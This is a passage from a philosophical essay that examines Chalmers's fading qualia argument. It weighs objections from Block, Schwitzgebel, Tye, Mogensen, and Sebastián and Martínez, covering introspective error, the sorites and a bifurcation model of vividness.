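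Chalmers ends his discussion of fading qualia in the 1996 book by suggesting that the same reasoning covers systems whose organisation is merely *similar* to that of a conscious brain. One could change Dave's organisation gradually while keeping him rational and preserving most of his beliefs about his experience. If his experience faded during the process, he would end up badly wrong about it, just as Joe would.

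This works only if the small differences become large enough to change what Joe thinks about his experience. Chalmers accepts that experience can fade when functioning changes with it. People's experience dims as they fall asleep, and they do not go on believing that they are wide awake. If half a brain's worth of chips made Joe say that the uniforms looked dull, it would not be strange for his experience to have faded, and Godfrey-Smith would have his alternative. Chalmers needs the differences to stay too small to affect Joe's judgments. If the chips only made Joe say "what a bright red" three milliseconds late, he would still be sincerely reporting a vivid colour, and the delay would not make that report correct if he was experiencing a tepid pink.

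This is partly an empirical matter. Seth describes methods for measuring whether a higher level of description is "causally closed", meaning that interventions at that level determine what happens there as fully as anything can, so knowing the finer details adds nothing. Engineers design computers to have this property, but there was no evolutionary pressure for brains to have it. Chirimuuta points out, however, that living systems keep their overall patterns steady while their material constantly changes, much as a tornado keeps its shape. If brains turned out to be closed at a level that silicon could reproduce, there would be good reason to think that a silicon copy could behave and judge as Dave does. To show that the copy also feels what Dave feels, Chalmers still relies on F6, the claim that a rational being could not be as wrong about its experience as Joe would have to be. He also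 cannot choose an arbitrarily coarse level of description, because a copy that matched Dave only in its overall inputs and outputs might not share Dave's judgments at all.

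## Joe, half neurons and half chips: whether he could be wrong about all his experience

Suppose surgeons can build chips that leave Dave's judgments and remarks unchanged, but that experience fades as the chips go in. Joe, about halfway along the series, praises the bright uniforms just as Dave does. He also complains about the noise and says his head is throbbing, but in Chalmers's version he hears the crowd only as a distant rumble and feels only the mildest twinge of a headache.

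Joe has also lost distinctions in his experience. Suppose the players wear crimson shirts with scarlet trim. Joe will remark on the two reds, and he can sort crimson swatches from scarlet ones as well as Dave can, but both colours look the same faded pink to him. Chalmers argues that distinctions must disappear before experience does. If they all lasted until the end and then vanished together, that would be another sudden disappearance, which F4 rules out.

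The lost distinctions are the hardest of Joe's errors to explain away. Block (2023), in *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, treats a person's concept of an experience as including a kind of sample of it. Joe's concept of a red experience would then contain a pink sample, and one could argue that he is right, in his own sense of the word, when he says the uniforms look red. But no change in the meanings of "crimson" and "scarlet" can make two identical experiences different. So F5, the claim that Joe is wrong about practically everything he experiences, may be slightly exaggerated, but he is still wrong about a lot.

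### Searle's patient

One way for Joe to have faded experience without being wrong about it is to be like Searle's patient, whose experience shrinks during the replacement. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees, the patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice, which he can no longer control, say "I see a red object in front of me." He has true beliefs about his experience but cannot express them. If Joe is like him, F5 is false.

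(Searle also considers a patient whom the silicon gradually paralyses. Chalmers sets this case aside, because a paralysed patient no longer has Dave's functional organisation.)

Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe could produce the trapped patient's beliefs. Joe's remaining neurons are the same as some of Dave's, receive the same signals, and respond in the same way. In Dave they help to support the belief that this is a nice basketball game, and nothing has happened to them in Joe that could turn this into the belief that he is going blind. The chips do what the missing neurons did, and Searle surely doesn't mean that the chips are thinking the horrified thoughts. The only remaining source for the beliefs would be some interaction between neurons and silicon that makes no difference to any of the brain's processing, which Chalmers calls magical.

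His reply assumes that a person's beliefs can't change unless the way their brain works also changes. He thinks only a very strong dualist would deny this. He can just about imagine a change of material turning a few experiences from red to blue, but the trapped patient's whole view of his situation has changed. If the same organisation produced enjoyment in neurons and despair in silicon, the rule connecting brains with beliefs would be completely arbitrary.

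Searle could answer that beliefs, like experiences, depend on what the brain is made of. That would fit his view of the Chinese room, but it would not support his case of the trapped patient. If belief needs neurons, removing neurons should leave Joe with fewer beliefs, not give him a new belief about blindness and a new desire to shout. Chalmers's reply is convincing on this point, even for a reader who rejects his general view of the mind.

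Block largely agrees with Chalmers about belief, though not about experience. According to Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* to a 2019 collection on Block's work, Block ties intelligence to computation, and the content of beliefs to their functional role and relations to the outside world. On his view, a robot with a silicon brain can therefore have beliefs and desires, but experience depends on biology. So Block can accept that Joe believes what Dave believes and still hold that Joe's experience has faded. He and Chalmers disagree about whether a being can have Dave's beliefs about experience without having anything like Dave's experience.

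### The premise and the evidence for it

Chalmers takes F6, the premise that rules Joe out, to mean that no rational system with unimpaired cognitive mechanisms could be massively wrong about its experience. He allows that people can be wrong about their experience, and that an irrational or cognitively impaired system could be massively wrong. He also exempts Robot, on the grounds that "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong."

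His evidence is that in every familiar case, conscious beings can generally judge their experience accurately when they are not distracted or irrational. He adds that when experience is fainter or poorer in ordinary life, functioning is different too. For example, a dog's colour experience is less rich than a person's, and its eyes and brain also distinguish fewer colours. Joe's visual system, however, distinguishes every wavelength that Dave's does.

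Mogensen stresses that Chalmers presents the premise as an empirical regularity. Block reports a related worry from Adam Pautz. If beings like Joe are logically possible, as Chalmers grants, then their absence from our world is a contingent fact, and it would be strange to establish such a fact by reasoning alone.

The empirical evidence supports the premise for people with ordinary brains, but something else has to justify extending it to a brain that is half silicon. Suppose we want to check whether Dave, who has an ordinary brain, is right about his own experience. He says two reds look different, so we ask him to sort some swatches, and he does it correctly. He says his headache is terrible, and we see him wince and reach for the aspirin. These checks give us some reason to trust Dave. Joe passes them too, but he would pass them whether or not his experience had faded, so we can't use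 them to check whether he is right about it.

Dave might say that he needs no checks, because he can simply tell what he is experiencing. Joe would say that too.

### Patients who deny what has happened to them

Some people do seem to be badly wrong about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, or blindness denial, have lost their sight through brain damage but insist they can see. They describe surroundings they can't see and make excuses when they bump into things. Chalmers accepts that they probably have no visual experience while believing that they do.

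Mogensen points out that Joe might closely resemble actual patients who are blind without noticing it. If the surgeons first replaced the neurons that carry visual information, one might expect Joe to lose all his visual experience while keeping the rest, and he would not notice the loss. Chalmers then has to explain why unnoticed blindness is so much harder to accept in Joe than in these patients.

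Chalmers answers that the patients are not fully rational. When the mechanisms that form beliefs are damaged, a person might believe anything, including that he is Napoleon. But Joe is sensible in conversation and draws reasonable conclusions from what he believes.

Joe does reason better than the patients, but this difference does not clearly help Chalmers. A patient with Anton syndrome has plenty of evidence that he is blind, such as walking into a table, and he ignores it or explains it away. Joe has no such evidence. He can catch a stray ball and read the scoreboard, and every signal that reaches his judgment is the one an intact visual system would have sent. If Joe is wrong about his experience, he needn't be irrational, because misleading evidence can deceive even someone who reasons well. To rule out a case like Joe's, Chalmers needs the further claim that a conscious being's experience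 is always available to its judgment, and the patients' poor reasoning doesn't support that claim.

Block discusses a different condition, anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which patients are paralysed on one side of the body and deny it. When a doctor asks such a patient to raise the paralysed arm, it stays still but the patient says it is moving. Patients do this even when they can see that the arm is still, and some complain freely about their other problems. They might be hallucinating the movement, but Block cites work by Fotopoulou and colleagues arguing that they probably aren't. If they are right, a patient may be experiencing a motionless arm while claiming that it moves.

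Block himself points out a gap in this evidence. He has watched quite a few videos of these patients, and nobody in them asks whether the patient has an *experience* as of moving the arm. The patients are wrong about their arms, but that doesn't establish that they are wrong about their experience. Block also concedes that they are irrational in at least one respect, since they try to walk on a paralysed leg and fall.

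Another of Block's cases comes closer to a direct conflict between experience and judgment. Pautz and Stoljar quote his account of a patient, GK, whose brain injury stops him from attending to an object on his left when there is another on his right. In two brain-imaging studies by Geraint Rees, GK denied seeing a face on the left, yet a brain area that responds to faces was almost as active as when he reported seeing one. Block suggests that GK may be having an experience of the face that he cannot know about. But the activity may equally be one part of what the brain needs for such an experience, with another part missing. If Block is right, GK is denying an experience he has, which is the opposite of Joe's error. The case makes it harder to treat a gap between experience and judgment as unthinkable, but it doesn't show that one exists.

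### What counts as a malfunction

Chalmers says that Joe suffers from no "functional pathology". Block's main objection, which does not depend on any of these patients, is that the phrase has two meanings.

In one sense, a system is free of pathology if its parts affect one another as they do in a normal person. Joe is healthy in this sense, because he is Dave's functional isomorph. In the other sense, the system's experiences must also have their normal effects. An experience of pink normally lets a person judge that he is seeing something pink. Joe's pink experience leads him to say that he sees bright red, and he may firmly deny seeing any pink. He is not healthy in this second sense, because his introspection doesn't work.

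Block sees no neutral reason to prefer the first sense. Preferring it on the grounds that functional organisation determines experience would assume what Chalmers is trying to prove. Chalmers could try to avoid the phrase by listing conditions that make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, none of which applies to Joe. But Block asks why Joe's own condition should not be on the list. He thinks we can only find out what belongs there by studying the mechanisms that lead from experience to judgment.

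He illustrates the point with a theory he does not take very seriously. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose think that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes in a cell's skeleton. The chips have no microtubules, so Joe has fewer than Dave. If the theory is true, Joe's experience could fade, and his judgments about it would be wrong because something other than microtubules would be causing them. Hameroff and Penrose could add that human introspection has been accurate in every familiar case, and that microtubules were at work in all of those cases. The evidence Chalmers cites therefore fits their theory as well as it fits his. Block says it fits his own, vaguer biological view equally well.

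Block's charge of begging the question is fair if Chalmers calls Joe healthy *because* his organisation is normal. But Chalmers has a weaker argument that avoids the charge. He and Block agree that Joe's reasoning, memory and attention work as they do in Dave. In all the clear cases where people are massively wrong about themselves, at least one of these faculties is impaired. Joe would be the first exception, which is some reason to doubt that he is possible, whether or not one accepts functionalism.

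Block replies that we should expect Joe to be the first of his kind, because nobody has ever had half a brain made of chips. He compares the case to texting himself "Just ran out of milk". The message is good evidence that he used to have milk, but it would be misleading if the world had come into existence a fraction of a second ago with the message already in it. Nothing like this has happened before, but Block says that does not make it impossible.

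The example may help Chalmers more than Block intends. Chalmers argues that Joe is implausible, and the hypothesis that the world has only just begun is about as implausible as a hypothesis can be. A closer comparison would be a phone that a friend has set to send "Just ran out of milk" every Friday, whatever is in the fridge. Anyone who knew about the setting would stop trusting the message, and wouldn't need a bizarre theory about the past to justify this. The surgeons have likewise fitted Joe with chips that send the usual signals whether or not he has the usual experiences, and the question is whether he still has them.

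### Reports that the chips guarantee

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) develops this point into an objection. He starts with the people Chalmers wants to persuade, who are unsure whether Robot is conscious. Robot insists that it is, and describes vivid red experiences. If they trusted these reports, they would not need an argument. So they already doubt that such reports from a silicon brain are a reliable sign of experience.

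Suppose the series has a hundred steps, with Dave at 0 and Robot at 100. Suppose also that if Robot has no experience, the system at step 60 has none either, while the system at step 55 might have a little. Someone who distrusts Robot should also distrust the system at 60. The system at 55 is almost the same as the one at 60, and it says the same things in the same way. Chalmers needs his audience to think that the system at 55 can't be badly wrong, but they already think that the one at 60 might be. Schwitzgebel sees no reason for them to extend their trust in Dave forward along the series rather than extend their distrust of Robot back.

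Insisting that introspection is infallible would not help. Someone who believes this can say that Robot does not really introspect, because it has no experience to introspect and only produces the same words. The question would then be whether the system at 55 really introspects.

Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe's mistake would be unsurprising. He uses a simplified picture, which he calls a cartoon, in which introspection happens in a single module. The module queries the visual areas of the brain about whether a red experience is going on, and forms a judgment from the signal that comes back. If surgeons replace the visual areas with silicon and leave the module alone, the chips do just what the neurons did. The module still gets the signal that means "red", so Joe would judge that he is having a vivid red experience whether or not he is having one. Any more realistic account has the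 same consequence, as long as the chips preserve every signal that introspection uses.

Probability theory gives a simple way to state what follows. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 50 per cent chance that Joe's experience has faded. Joe then praises the vivid uniforms. He was certain to do this if his experience had faded, and certain to do it if it hadn't. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that it has faded is now

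(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5,

so his remark has changed nothing. The same is true of anything else he says, for any starting probability.

This is very damaging to a practical proposal by the philosopher Susan Schneider. In her chip test, surgeons replace parts of a person's brain with chips made of some candidate material, while the person checks for any loss of experience. Schwitzgebel and David Billy Udell criticised the test in 2021 on much the same grounds. The test could expose a bad chip. If the person says that the left half of the room has gone dark, the chip has evidently failed to do what the old neurons did. But if the person notices nothing, the experience may have survived, or it may have faded while the chip sent all the right signals. The better the chips are, the less we can learn about experience from a reassuring report.

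Chalmers's argument is less vulnerable to Schwitzgebel's objection than the chip test is, because Chalmers does not treat Joe's reports as evidence that Joe's experience is vivid. He knows before the surgery begins what Joe will say. His evidence is that conscious beings are generally accurate about their own experience. He can reply to Schwitzgebel that Joe is conscious and Robot is not, so a principle about conscious beings applies only to Joe.

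But being conscious wouldn't obviously make Joe any more accurate. If he has a faint pink experience, he is conscious, but his introspective processes still receive the signal that normally goes with bright red. The pink could correct his judgment only by making some difference to those processes, which it can't do in a functional isomorph. Given Schwitzgebel's objection, Chalmers has a regularity observed in ordinary people and no independent reason to think it holds in Joe.

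Schwitzgebel has also argued that introspection is unreliable even in ordinary people, though his objection to Chalmers does not rely on this. People disagree about whether they constantly feel their shoes or feel them only when they think about their feet. At least some of them are probably wrong about an experience they have every day. Chalmers could reply that Joe's mistakes are much worse, because they concern a bright colour at the centre of his attention. That seems right, so everyday mistakes of this sort are only weak evidence against the premise.

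None of this leads Schwitzgebel to doubt that silicon isomorphs would be conscious. He defends a similar conclusion by arguing instead that if consciousness required the right material, humans would have to be suspiciously lucky to be among the few intelligent species in the universe made of it.

### Tye's version of the argument

Michael Tye defended a stronger form of the premise in *Homunculi Heads and Silicon Chips*, a chapter in the 2019 collection. Chalmers allows that Robot, the being at the end of the replacement process, could be wrong about having experiences. Tye applies the premise to Robot too, and finds it very implausible that Robot could be fully rational yet radically mistaken about its own phenomenal life.

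Block answered in the same volume and later repeated his answer in his book. He complains that Tye appeals to plausibility at every crucial point, and counts ten uses of the word or its variants. Chalmers at least appeals to observed cases, whereas Tye seems to rely on an armchair intuition about what rational beings are like. Ian Phillips, who reviewed *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness* for the journal *Mind*, similarly complains that another part of Tye's chapter uses "surely" and "patently" in place of an argument.

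Tye also has an argument about the word "pain". When Dave uses the word, it refers to a state whose essence is how it feels. If experience disappeared during the replacement, Robot would be using the same word for a state with no feel at all. So at some point a new concept would have replaced the old one, without anyone introducing it or noticing. Tye thinks this would be unlike any other case of acquiring a concept, and that it is more reasonable to say that the concept and the feeling both stay the same.

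Block replies using his idea of samples. If a concept of pain includes a sample of pain, the concept changes when the sample does. Joe's concept would contain a fainter sample than Dave's, and Robot's would contain a sample of nothing. Block agrees that this is unlike the usual ways of acquiring a concept, but does not think this counts against it, since having one's neurons replaced is also unusual.

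Tye's wider position also makes his premise hard to use in support of Chalmers. According to Phillips, Tye denies that a system like Block's population of China would be conscious, but accepts that a person whose neurons had gradually been replaced by chips would be. Tye concludes that a system's experience depends on its history as well as its function. It seems to follow that two systems with the same organisation could differ in experience because one began as Dave and the other was built in a factory. The factory-built system would insist just as firmly that it was in pain. Unless Tye denies that it is rational or that it has beliefs about its experience, he has to accept the sort of mistake he finds so implausible at the end of the replacement. Even if his argument succeeds, it supports something narrower than organisational invariance.

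### How much of the premise is left

The well-supported version of F6 is that people with ordinary brains, when rational and attentive, are right about the main features of their experience, such as whether a colour in front of them looks vivid or a headache hurts badly. The objections give little reason to doubt this, but it does not rule out Joe being wrong about all his experience, because his brain is not ordinary.

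A broader version would apply to any conscious being whose reasoning and attention work as an ordinary person's do, whatever its brain is made of. This would rule out Joe's being wrong about all his experience, unless, as Mogensen proposes, it is indeterminate whether Joe is conscious at all. But the evidence fits both versions, so a defender of the broader one needs some other reason to accept it.

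Simplicity is one reason to prefer the broader version, which does not mention neurons, since a principle without a special clause about material is usually preferable to one with it. Phillips makes a similar point against Block's biological view, suggesting that, other things being equal, we should prefer the boldest and most general theory that fits the data. But a functionalist could also use simplicity to support organisational invariance directly, and Joe's case would then add little except a vivid picture of how untidy the alternative is.

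Natural selection might seem to provide another reason to think Joe could not be wrong about all his experience. Selection acts on what brains do, and Joe's brain does what Dave's does. If introspection could be accurate in Dave and wildly wrong in Joe, selection could not have favoured the accurate kind over the other, and it may look like luck that ours is accurate. On Block's view, though, human experiences are biological states that cause people's judgments about them. Our ancestors' brains contained only neurons, so they did not need introspection that could tell a neuron from a perfect imitation. Introspection could therefore be accurate in humans and wrong in Joe, just as a smoke alarm that reliably detects house fires can be set off by a fog machine.

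The broader version is therefore a reasonable guess from the human case, and its strength depends on what a person already thinks about the role of material in experience. Someone with no view about what experience depends on should find Joe at least somewhat improbable, since he would break a regularity that has held so far. Someone who already has reasons to think that experience depends on biology will expect the regularity to fail in a half-silicon brain, so accepting Joe makes their view only slightly less plausible. Mogensen, who rejects the fading argument for other reasons, agrees that Chalmers's assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis, but says he would not be surprised if someone found one, because there is obviously something bizarre about Joe.

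## The heap of sand: whether the argument is a sorites

The surgeons turn Dave into Robot through billions of replacements, each too small to seem to matter. Philosophers have distrusted arguments built this way since antiquity. The standard example is the sorites, named after the Greek word for a heap, and one can easily write a parallel argument about neurons.

| | Sand | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
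| Starting point | A pile of a million grains is a heap. | Dave is conscious. |
| Step | Taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap. | Replacing one neuron with a chip never ends consciousness. |
| Conclusion | One grain is a heap. | Robot is conscious. |

Applying the second premise of the sand argument 999,999 times leads to the false conclusion that a single grain is a heap. A million grains make a heap and the logic is valid, so the second premise must be at fault, even though nobody can point to a grain whose removal turns a heap into something else.

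An argument made of many small steps can be sound. Adding 2 to an even number always gives another even number, so you can repeat this a billion times and the result will still be even. The premise about neurons might be like that. If organisational invariance is true, replacing a neuron with a perfect chip never ends consciousness, and neither does replacing all of them. But people who already accept organisational invariance don't need the argument, and those who suspect that experience depends on neurons will think the premise is more like the one about sand.

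*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* attributes to functionalists an induction that justifies each step on the grounds that the change is negligible. The same reasoning fails for a heap of sand, which disappears if enough grains are removed one at a time. If each of Dave's 86 billion neurons contributed equally to the vividness of his experience, losing any one of them would be negligible, but losing them all would leave no vividness.

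### Chalmers's argument applied to sand

Chalmers thinks people who call his argument a sorites have read it superficially. In 1996 he wrote out a version of the neuron argument, agreed that it would be a sorites, and denied that it was his. A sorites works by treating something as all-or-nothing when it comes in degrees. Chalmers allows that experience might fade by degrees along the series. He rejects the systems in the middle because of Joe's mistakes, which have nothing to do with the size of the steps.

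We can check whether the fading qualia argument is a sorites by applying it to a heap of sand. Suppose someone wants to prove that a single grain is a heap, and assumes for the sake of argument that it isn't. As grains are taken away, a large heap must either stop being a heap when a single grain is removed or shrink through smaller and smaller heaps. The first doesn't happen, so there are small heaps. To conclude that a single grain is a heap, the arguer must also claim that small heaps are impossible. That claim is false, since even a little spilled sugar can form a small heap.

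So when Chalmers's argument is applied to sand, it fails at a premise that is easy to identify and plainly false, and no paradox results. The matching premise in his own argument is F6, the claim that nobody could be as wrong as Joe. F6 may also be false, but if it is, the reason concerns introspection. Mogensen thinks the argument is obviously similar to a sorites, but agrees that Chalmers does not use the premise that if one system is conscious, the next one is too. Chalmers allows experience to fade to nothing, so he seems to allow that a single replacement could take a system from very faint experience to none.

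F2 could still contain a sorites, because it produces the series by repeating one small change. If the chips are perfect, this is not a problem, because each replacement preserves Dave's organisation exactly. If the chips are only close copies, small differences can add up, so the thousandth system could be very like the 999th and not much like Dave. Someone who relies on close copies therefore has to add up the differences between Dave and the later systems, not just show that each system resembles the one before.

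### Why experience should not vanish all at once

F4 states that experience does not go from vivid to nothing at a single replacement. Chalmers's main reason is that all known fundamental laws are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in one magnitude makes only a small change in any magnitude that depends on it. Combining continuous dependences never produces a discontinuous one, so Chalmers argues that suddenly disappearing qualia would need a kind of law unlike any known fundamental law. He would be using the sorites premise if his only reason for F4 were that one neuron is too small to matter.

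This rules out a jump but not a steep slope. Suppose vividness, on a scale where Dave's is 1, drops from 0.9 to 0 when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. The drop might still be smooth over smaller steps. Chalmers responds by slowing the surgery down and replacing that neuron a few molecules at a time. If vividness falls smoothly, then at some point during the replacement it is 0.45, and the patient at that point is Joe. If it doesn't, changing a few molecules wipes out a whole field of experience. So a steep slope still includes Joe, but only in a very short stretch of the series.

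The argument relies on an analogy between laws about experience and the laws of physics. The analogy suits Chalmers, who thinks that basic laws connect experience with physical processes. It is less compelling for someone who thinks that an experience *is* a certain brain process. They may not need any extra law, and may expect experience to behave like other large-scale phenomena, which can change abruptly. For example, a bridge can stay up as it loses many bolts, then collapse when it loses one more, even though no law of nature is discontinuous.

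### A tipping point for vividness

In *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, Sebastián and Martínez (2024) argue that Chalmers's argument falls into a "gradualist trap". They grant that a system governed by a continuous equation cannot jump instantaneously. But such a system usually spends most of its time near a few stable levels, and a tiny change in underlying conditions can abruptly change which stable levels exist.

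Their example, as Mogensen reports it, is an equation for the vividness of a person's experience, *H*:

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

The left-hand side is the rate at which vividness changes over time, and *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons in the brain. (*L* will take negative values below, so it can't be a plain count. It has to measure the number of neurons from some baseline.)

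Vividness stays steady when the right-hand side is zero. This always happens at *H* = 0. It also happens when *L* + *H*² − *H*⁴ = 0. Writing *x* for *H*² turns this into an ordinary quadratic, *x*² − *x* − *L* = 0, with the solutions

*x* = (1 ± √(1 + 4*L*)) / 2.

For example, if *L* = −0.1, the square root is √0.6, or about 0.775. The larger solution is then *x* = 0.887, and its square root gives *H* = 0.94. The smaller solution gives *H* = 0.34. The other values follow in the same way:

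| *L* | Upper steady level of *H* | Lower steady level of *H* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| −0.2 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Below −0.25 | None | None |

When *L* = −0.2, the rate of change at different values of *H* shows which levels are stable. At *H* = 0.9 the rate is −0.04, so vividness falls. At 0.8 it is +0.02, so vividness rises. Both movements lead back to 0.85, which is therefore stable. At *H* = 0.4 the rate is −0.03 and vividness sinks to zero, so the lower level, 0.53, is a threshold. A person recovers if their vividness is above it and loses experience if it is below.

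As the surgeons remove neurons, *L* goes down, and the upper level and the threshold move towards each other until they meet at *L* = −0.25, where *H* is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If *L* falls any further, 1 + 4*L* is negative, the quadratic has no real solutions, and zero is the only steady level left. This change is called a bifurcation. Removing one more neuron can therefore take a person's vividness from steady at 0.71 to falling to zero.

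Chalmers considered nonlinear dynamics in a 1995 footnote. He replied that even when a small change in one magnitude produces a large change in another, the dependence is continuous, so there will be intermediate cases with intermediate values, and qualia will fade. This reply works if vividness only falls steeply, but it doesn't quite answer Sebastián and Martínez's model, in which no system *settles* at a vividness between 0.71 and 0. The settled values go from fairly vivid experience to none, although the equation is continuous.

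It doesn't follow that Sebastián and Martínez have ruled out Joe. Mogensen points out that *H* still passes continuously from its positive value to zero, and that the model doesn't specify how quickly. Just below the tipping point, vividness takes about 15 units of time to fall from 0.6 to 0.1. If a unit is a fifth of a second, the fall lasts three seconds, during which a conscious, rational person with faded experience praises the bright uniforms. If a unit is a millisecond, the fall lasts 15 milliseconds, which is hardly long enough for anyone to hold a false belief. To rule out Joe, Sebastián and Martínez need a reason to believe that the fall is about that fast.

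Some fading also happens before the tipping point. If Dave starts at *L* = 2, his vividness is √2, or 1.41, and it has halved by the time *L* reaches −0.25. The last person before the collapse is then permanently a milder version of Joe, without any tipping. After the collapse, when *H* is small, vividness halves about every three units of time but never reaches zero, so the model, taken literally, describes experience that keeps fading without ever disappearing.

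Mogensen mainly objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this one. They say only that we should not assume otherwise. He adds that the discontinuous change in their model is in a level's stability, which is arguably not a magnitude. If so, the model is not a counterexample to Chalmers's claim about known laws.

The model also has the odd consequence that experience depends partly on a person's past. Between *L* = −0.25 and *L* = 0, both zero and the upper level are stable, so two people with *L* = −0.1 could have the same neurons, chips and brain activity, and differ only in their pasts, yet one could have a vividness of 0.94 while the other had none. Michael Tye, who thinks that experience depends partly on a system's history, might accept this. But most people who doubt that Robot is conscious think that experience depends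 on what a brain is made of *now*. A falling bridge at least changes its physical position from one moment to the next. In the model, vividness falls after the surgeons have finished, while the brain's material and functioning stay the same.

### An actual tipping point

Falling asleep, Chalmers's everyday example of fading experience, may be less gradual than he supposed. In *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings of the brain's electrical activity from 1,011 people as they fell asleep. They described each short stretch of a recording by 47 features and measured how far these were from the same person's features at the onset of sleep. On average, this distance stayed fairly steady until about ten minutes before sleep, then dropped sharply.

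A curve with a tipping point four and a half minutes before sleep fitted the average very well (*R*² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit for individuals was looser, averaging 0.69 among the 603 people whose recordings Li and colleagues could fit and who then slept steadily. The recordings also became more sluggish as the tipping point approached, with each moment resembling the one before more closely, which is a common warning sign in systems that are about to tip.

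So a brain can go through a bifurcation as it leaves waking consciousness, which makes the general idea behind the model more credible. But the study measured electrical activity, not vividness, and the drop took minutes and passed through every intermediate value. Chalmers would also insist that the brain's functioning changes when someone falls asleep, whereas it stays the same in the replacement series.

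### Gaps that nobody notices

In 1995 Chalmers gave another reason to reject suddenly disappearing qualia. If replacing a single neuron with a chip eliminated a whole field of experience, we could make that experience disappear and return by switching between the two, which he found bizarre.

(In the bifurcation model, the switch would work only once. After vividness had fallen towards zero, putting one neuron back would not restore it, because zero is still stable just above *L* = −0.25. The surgeons would have to put back enough neurons to raise *L* above 0.)

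Mogensen replies that something similar may already happen in everyone. Some psychologists think that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and there may be gaps between them. Nobody would notice the gaps, because nobody would be having any experience during them.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments with verniers, which are pairs of vertical bars with one bar shifted slightly to the left or right of the other. When two verniers with opposite shifts appear in quick succession, taking 60 milliseconds altogether, people see a single vernier that blends the two. *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski 2016) describes a study in which magnetic pulses to the back of the brain changed which shift dominated, even when the pulse came up to 400 milliseconds after the bars appeared. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski conclude that the brain analyses visual information unconsciously,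 and that the result becomes conscious all at once, at a particular moment. They leave open whether each conscious percept lasts until the next one replaces it, or lasts only a moment and leaves a gap.

*Consciousness Without Content*, a review, reports that defenders of continuous perception think the same evidence fits their own models. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, defend the view that perception is discrete against one such group of critics and describe the question as still under debate.

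Even if the gaps are real, they help only a little. They suggest that experience could blink in and out without anyone noticing, so Chalmers should not treat unnoticed blinking as absurd in itself. But the brain is presumably doing something different during a frame than during a gap, whereas flipping the switch between a neuron and its chip changes nothing in the brain's processing. The switch could also stay on the chip for much longer than a gap between frames. If it stayed there for ten minutes and then flipped back, Dave would remember ten minutes of vivid basketball that he never experienced. His mistake would be less strange than Joe's because it is about the past, but it would be much bigger than missing a twentieth of a second.

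Herzog and colleagues also speculate that a percept becomes conscious only when the brain's processing reaches an attractor, a stable state towards which nearby states move. Stability can end abruptly, so this idea might seem to rescue the bifurcation model. Mogensen considers whether consciousness might depend on some variable being at a stable level. He says the variable can't be vividness, because any positive vividness means there is experience, whether or not it is stable, and he does not see what else it could be. The variable could be the state of the brain's processing, but that would not distinguish Robot from Dave. Chips that do exactly what the neurons did will preserve the attractors too, so the processing would be equally stable in both.

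### The last trace of experience

Chalmers also rejects suddenly disappearing qualia because any particular cut-off would be arbitrary. There seems to be no reason for experience to vanish when the brain is 50 per cent neurons rather than 25 per cent. This reasoning does resemble the sorites. A cut-off between heaps and other piles would be just as arbitrary, which is a large part of why the false premise about sand is tempting.

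The complaint about arbitrariness applies however much experience is lost at the cut-off. If experience fades by degrees and there is always a definite answer to whether any is left, then one system in the series has the last trace of it and the next has none. That cut-off is as arbitrary as any point where vivid experience might vanish. Chalmers is willing to allow a cut-off after gradual fading, at least for the sake of argument, so arbitrariness alone can't be his reason for rejecting a sudden one. In any case, physicists accept numbers that nobody can explain, such as the mass of the electron.

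In a different part of his 1996 book, Chalmers seems less willing to allow even the loss of a last trace. He finds it odd to suppose that a system with *n* elements could not be conscious while one with *n* + 1 elements could. With baldness, he says, we can avoid choosing a number of hairs by saying that it is indeterminate when baldness begins, but it is much less plausible that it could be indeterminate whether a system is conscious. (Schwitzgebel defends the opposite view in *Borderline consciousness*.)

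If the oddity were an impossibility, no single replacement could end consciousness. That is the second premise of the neuron sorites, and it would let us infer Robot's consciousness from Dave's without any need for Joe. But Chalmers grants that experience might begin at some particular point, and says only that a theory that does not need such a point is simpler. He offers this as one consideration in favour of saying that even a thermostat has some very simple experience. So he does not contradict himself when he lets Joe's experience fade to nothing, though he evidently would not expect it to happen.

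The sorites objection therefore defeats the induction over single neurons and the complaint about arbitrary cut-offs, but Chalmers needs neither. His case against suddenly disappearing qualia can rest on the continuity of known laws, which is a reasonable though not conclusive ground for F4. But continuity doesn't establish whether every system in the series has a definite amount of experience. F3 assumes that each one does, since it allows experience to disappear only all at once or by degrees. A pile of forty grains may be neither clearly a heap nor clearly not one, and that doesn't make it a faint heap. Similarly, a half-silicon brain might be neither clearly conscious nor clearly not, without having faint experience.

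## A half-silicon brain that is neither clearly conscious nor clearly not

Suppose a bronze statue of Aristotle stands on a pedestal, and someone replaces the bronze with gold, one imperceptibly small piece at a time, without changing the statue's shape. Somewhere in the middle, it is indeterminate whether the statue is a bronze, so it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal. But there is never a bronze of Plato or anyone else there.

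Mogensen uses this example to show how Dave's experience could disappear without fading. In the middle of the series, it is indeterminate whether Joe has exactly the vivid experience that Dave has, and determinate that he has no other experience, such as seeing a tepid pink where Dave sees red. So it is indeterminate whether Joe experiences anything at all.

### Experience as brain activity

The proposal is meant for people who already suspect that consciousness depends on biology. They might compare consciousness with water. Water is the liquid form of H₂O, so a different liquid would not be water just because it was clear and drinkable. Similarly, an experience might be a pattern of activity in brain tissue, in which case the same pattern in another material would not be an experience.

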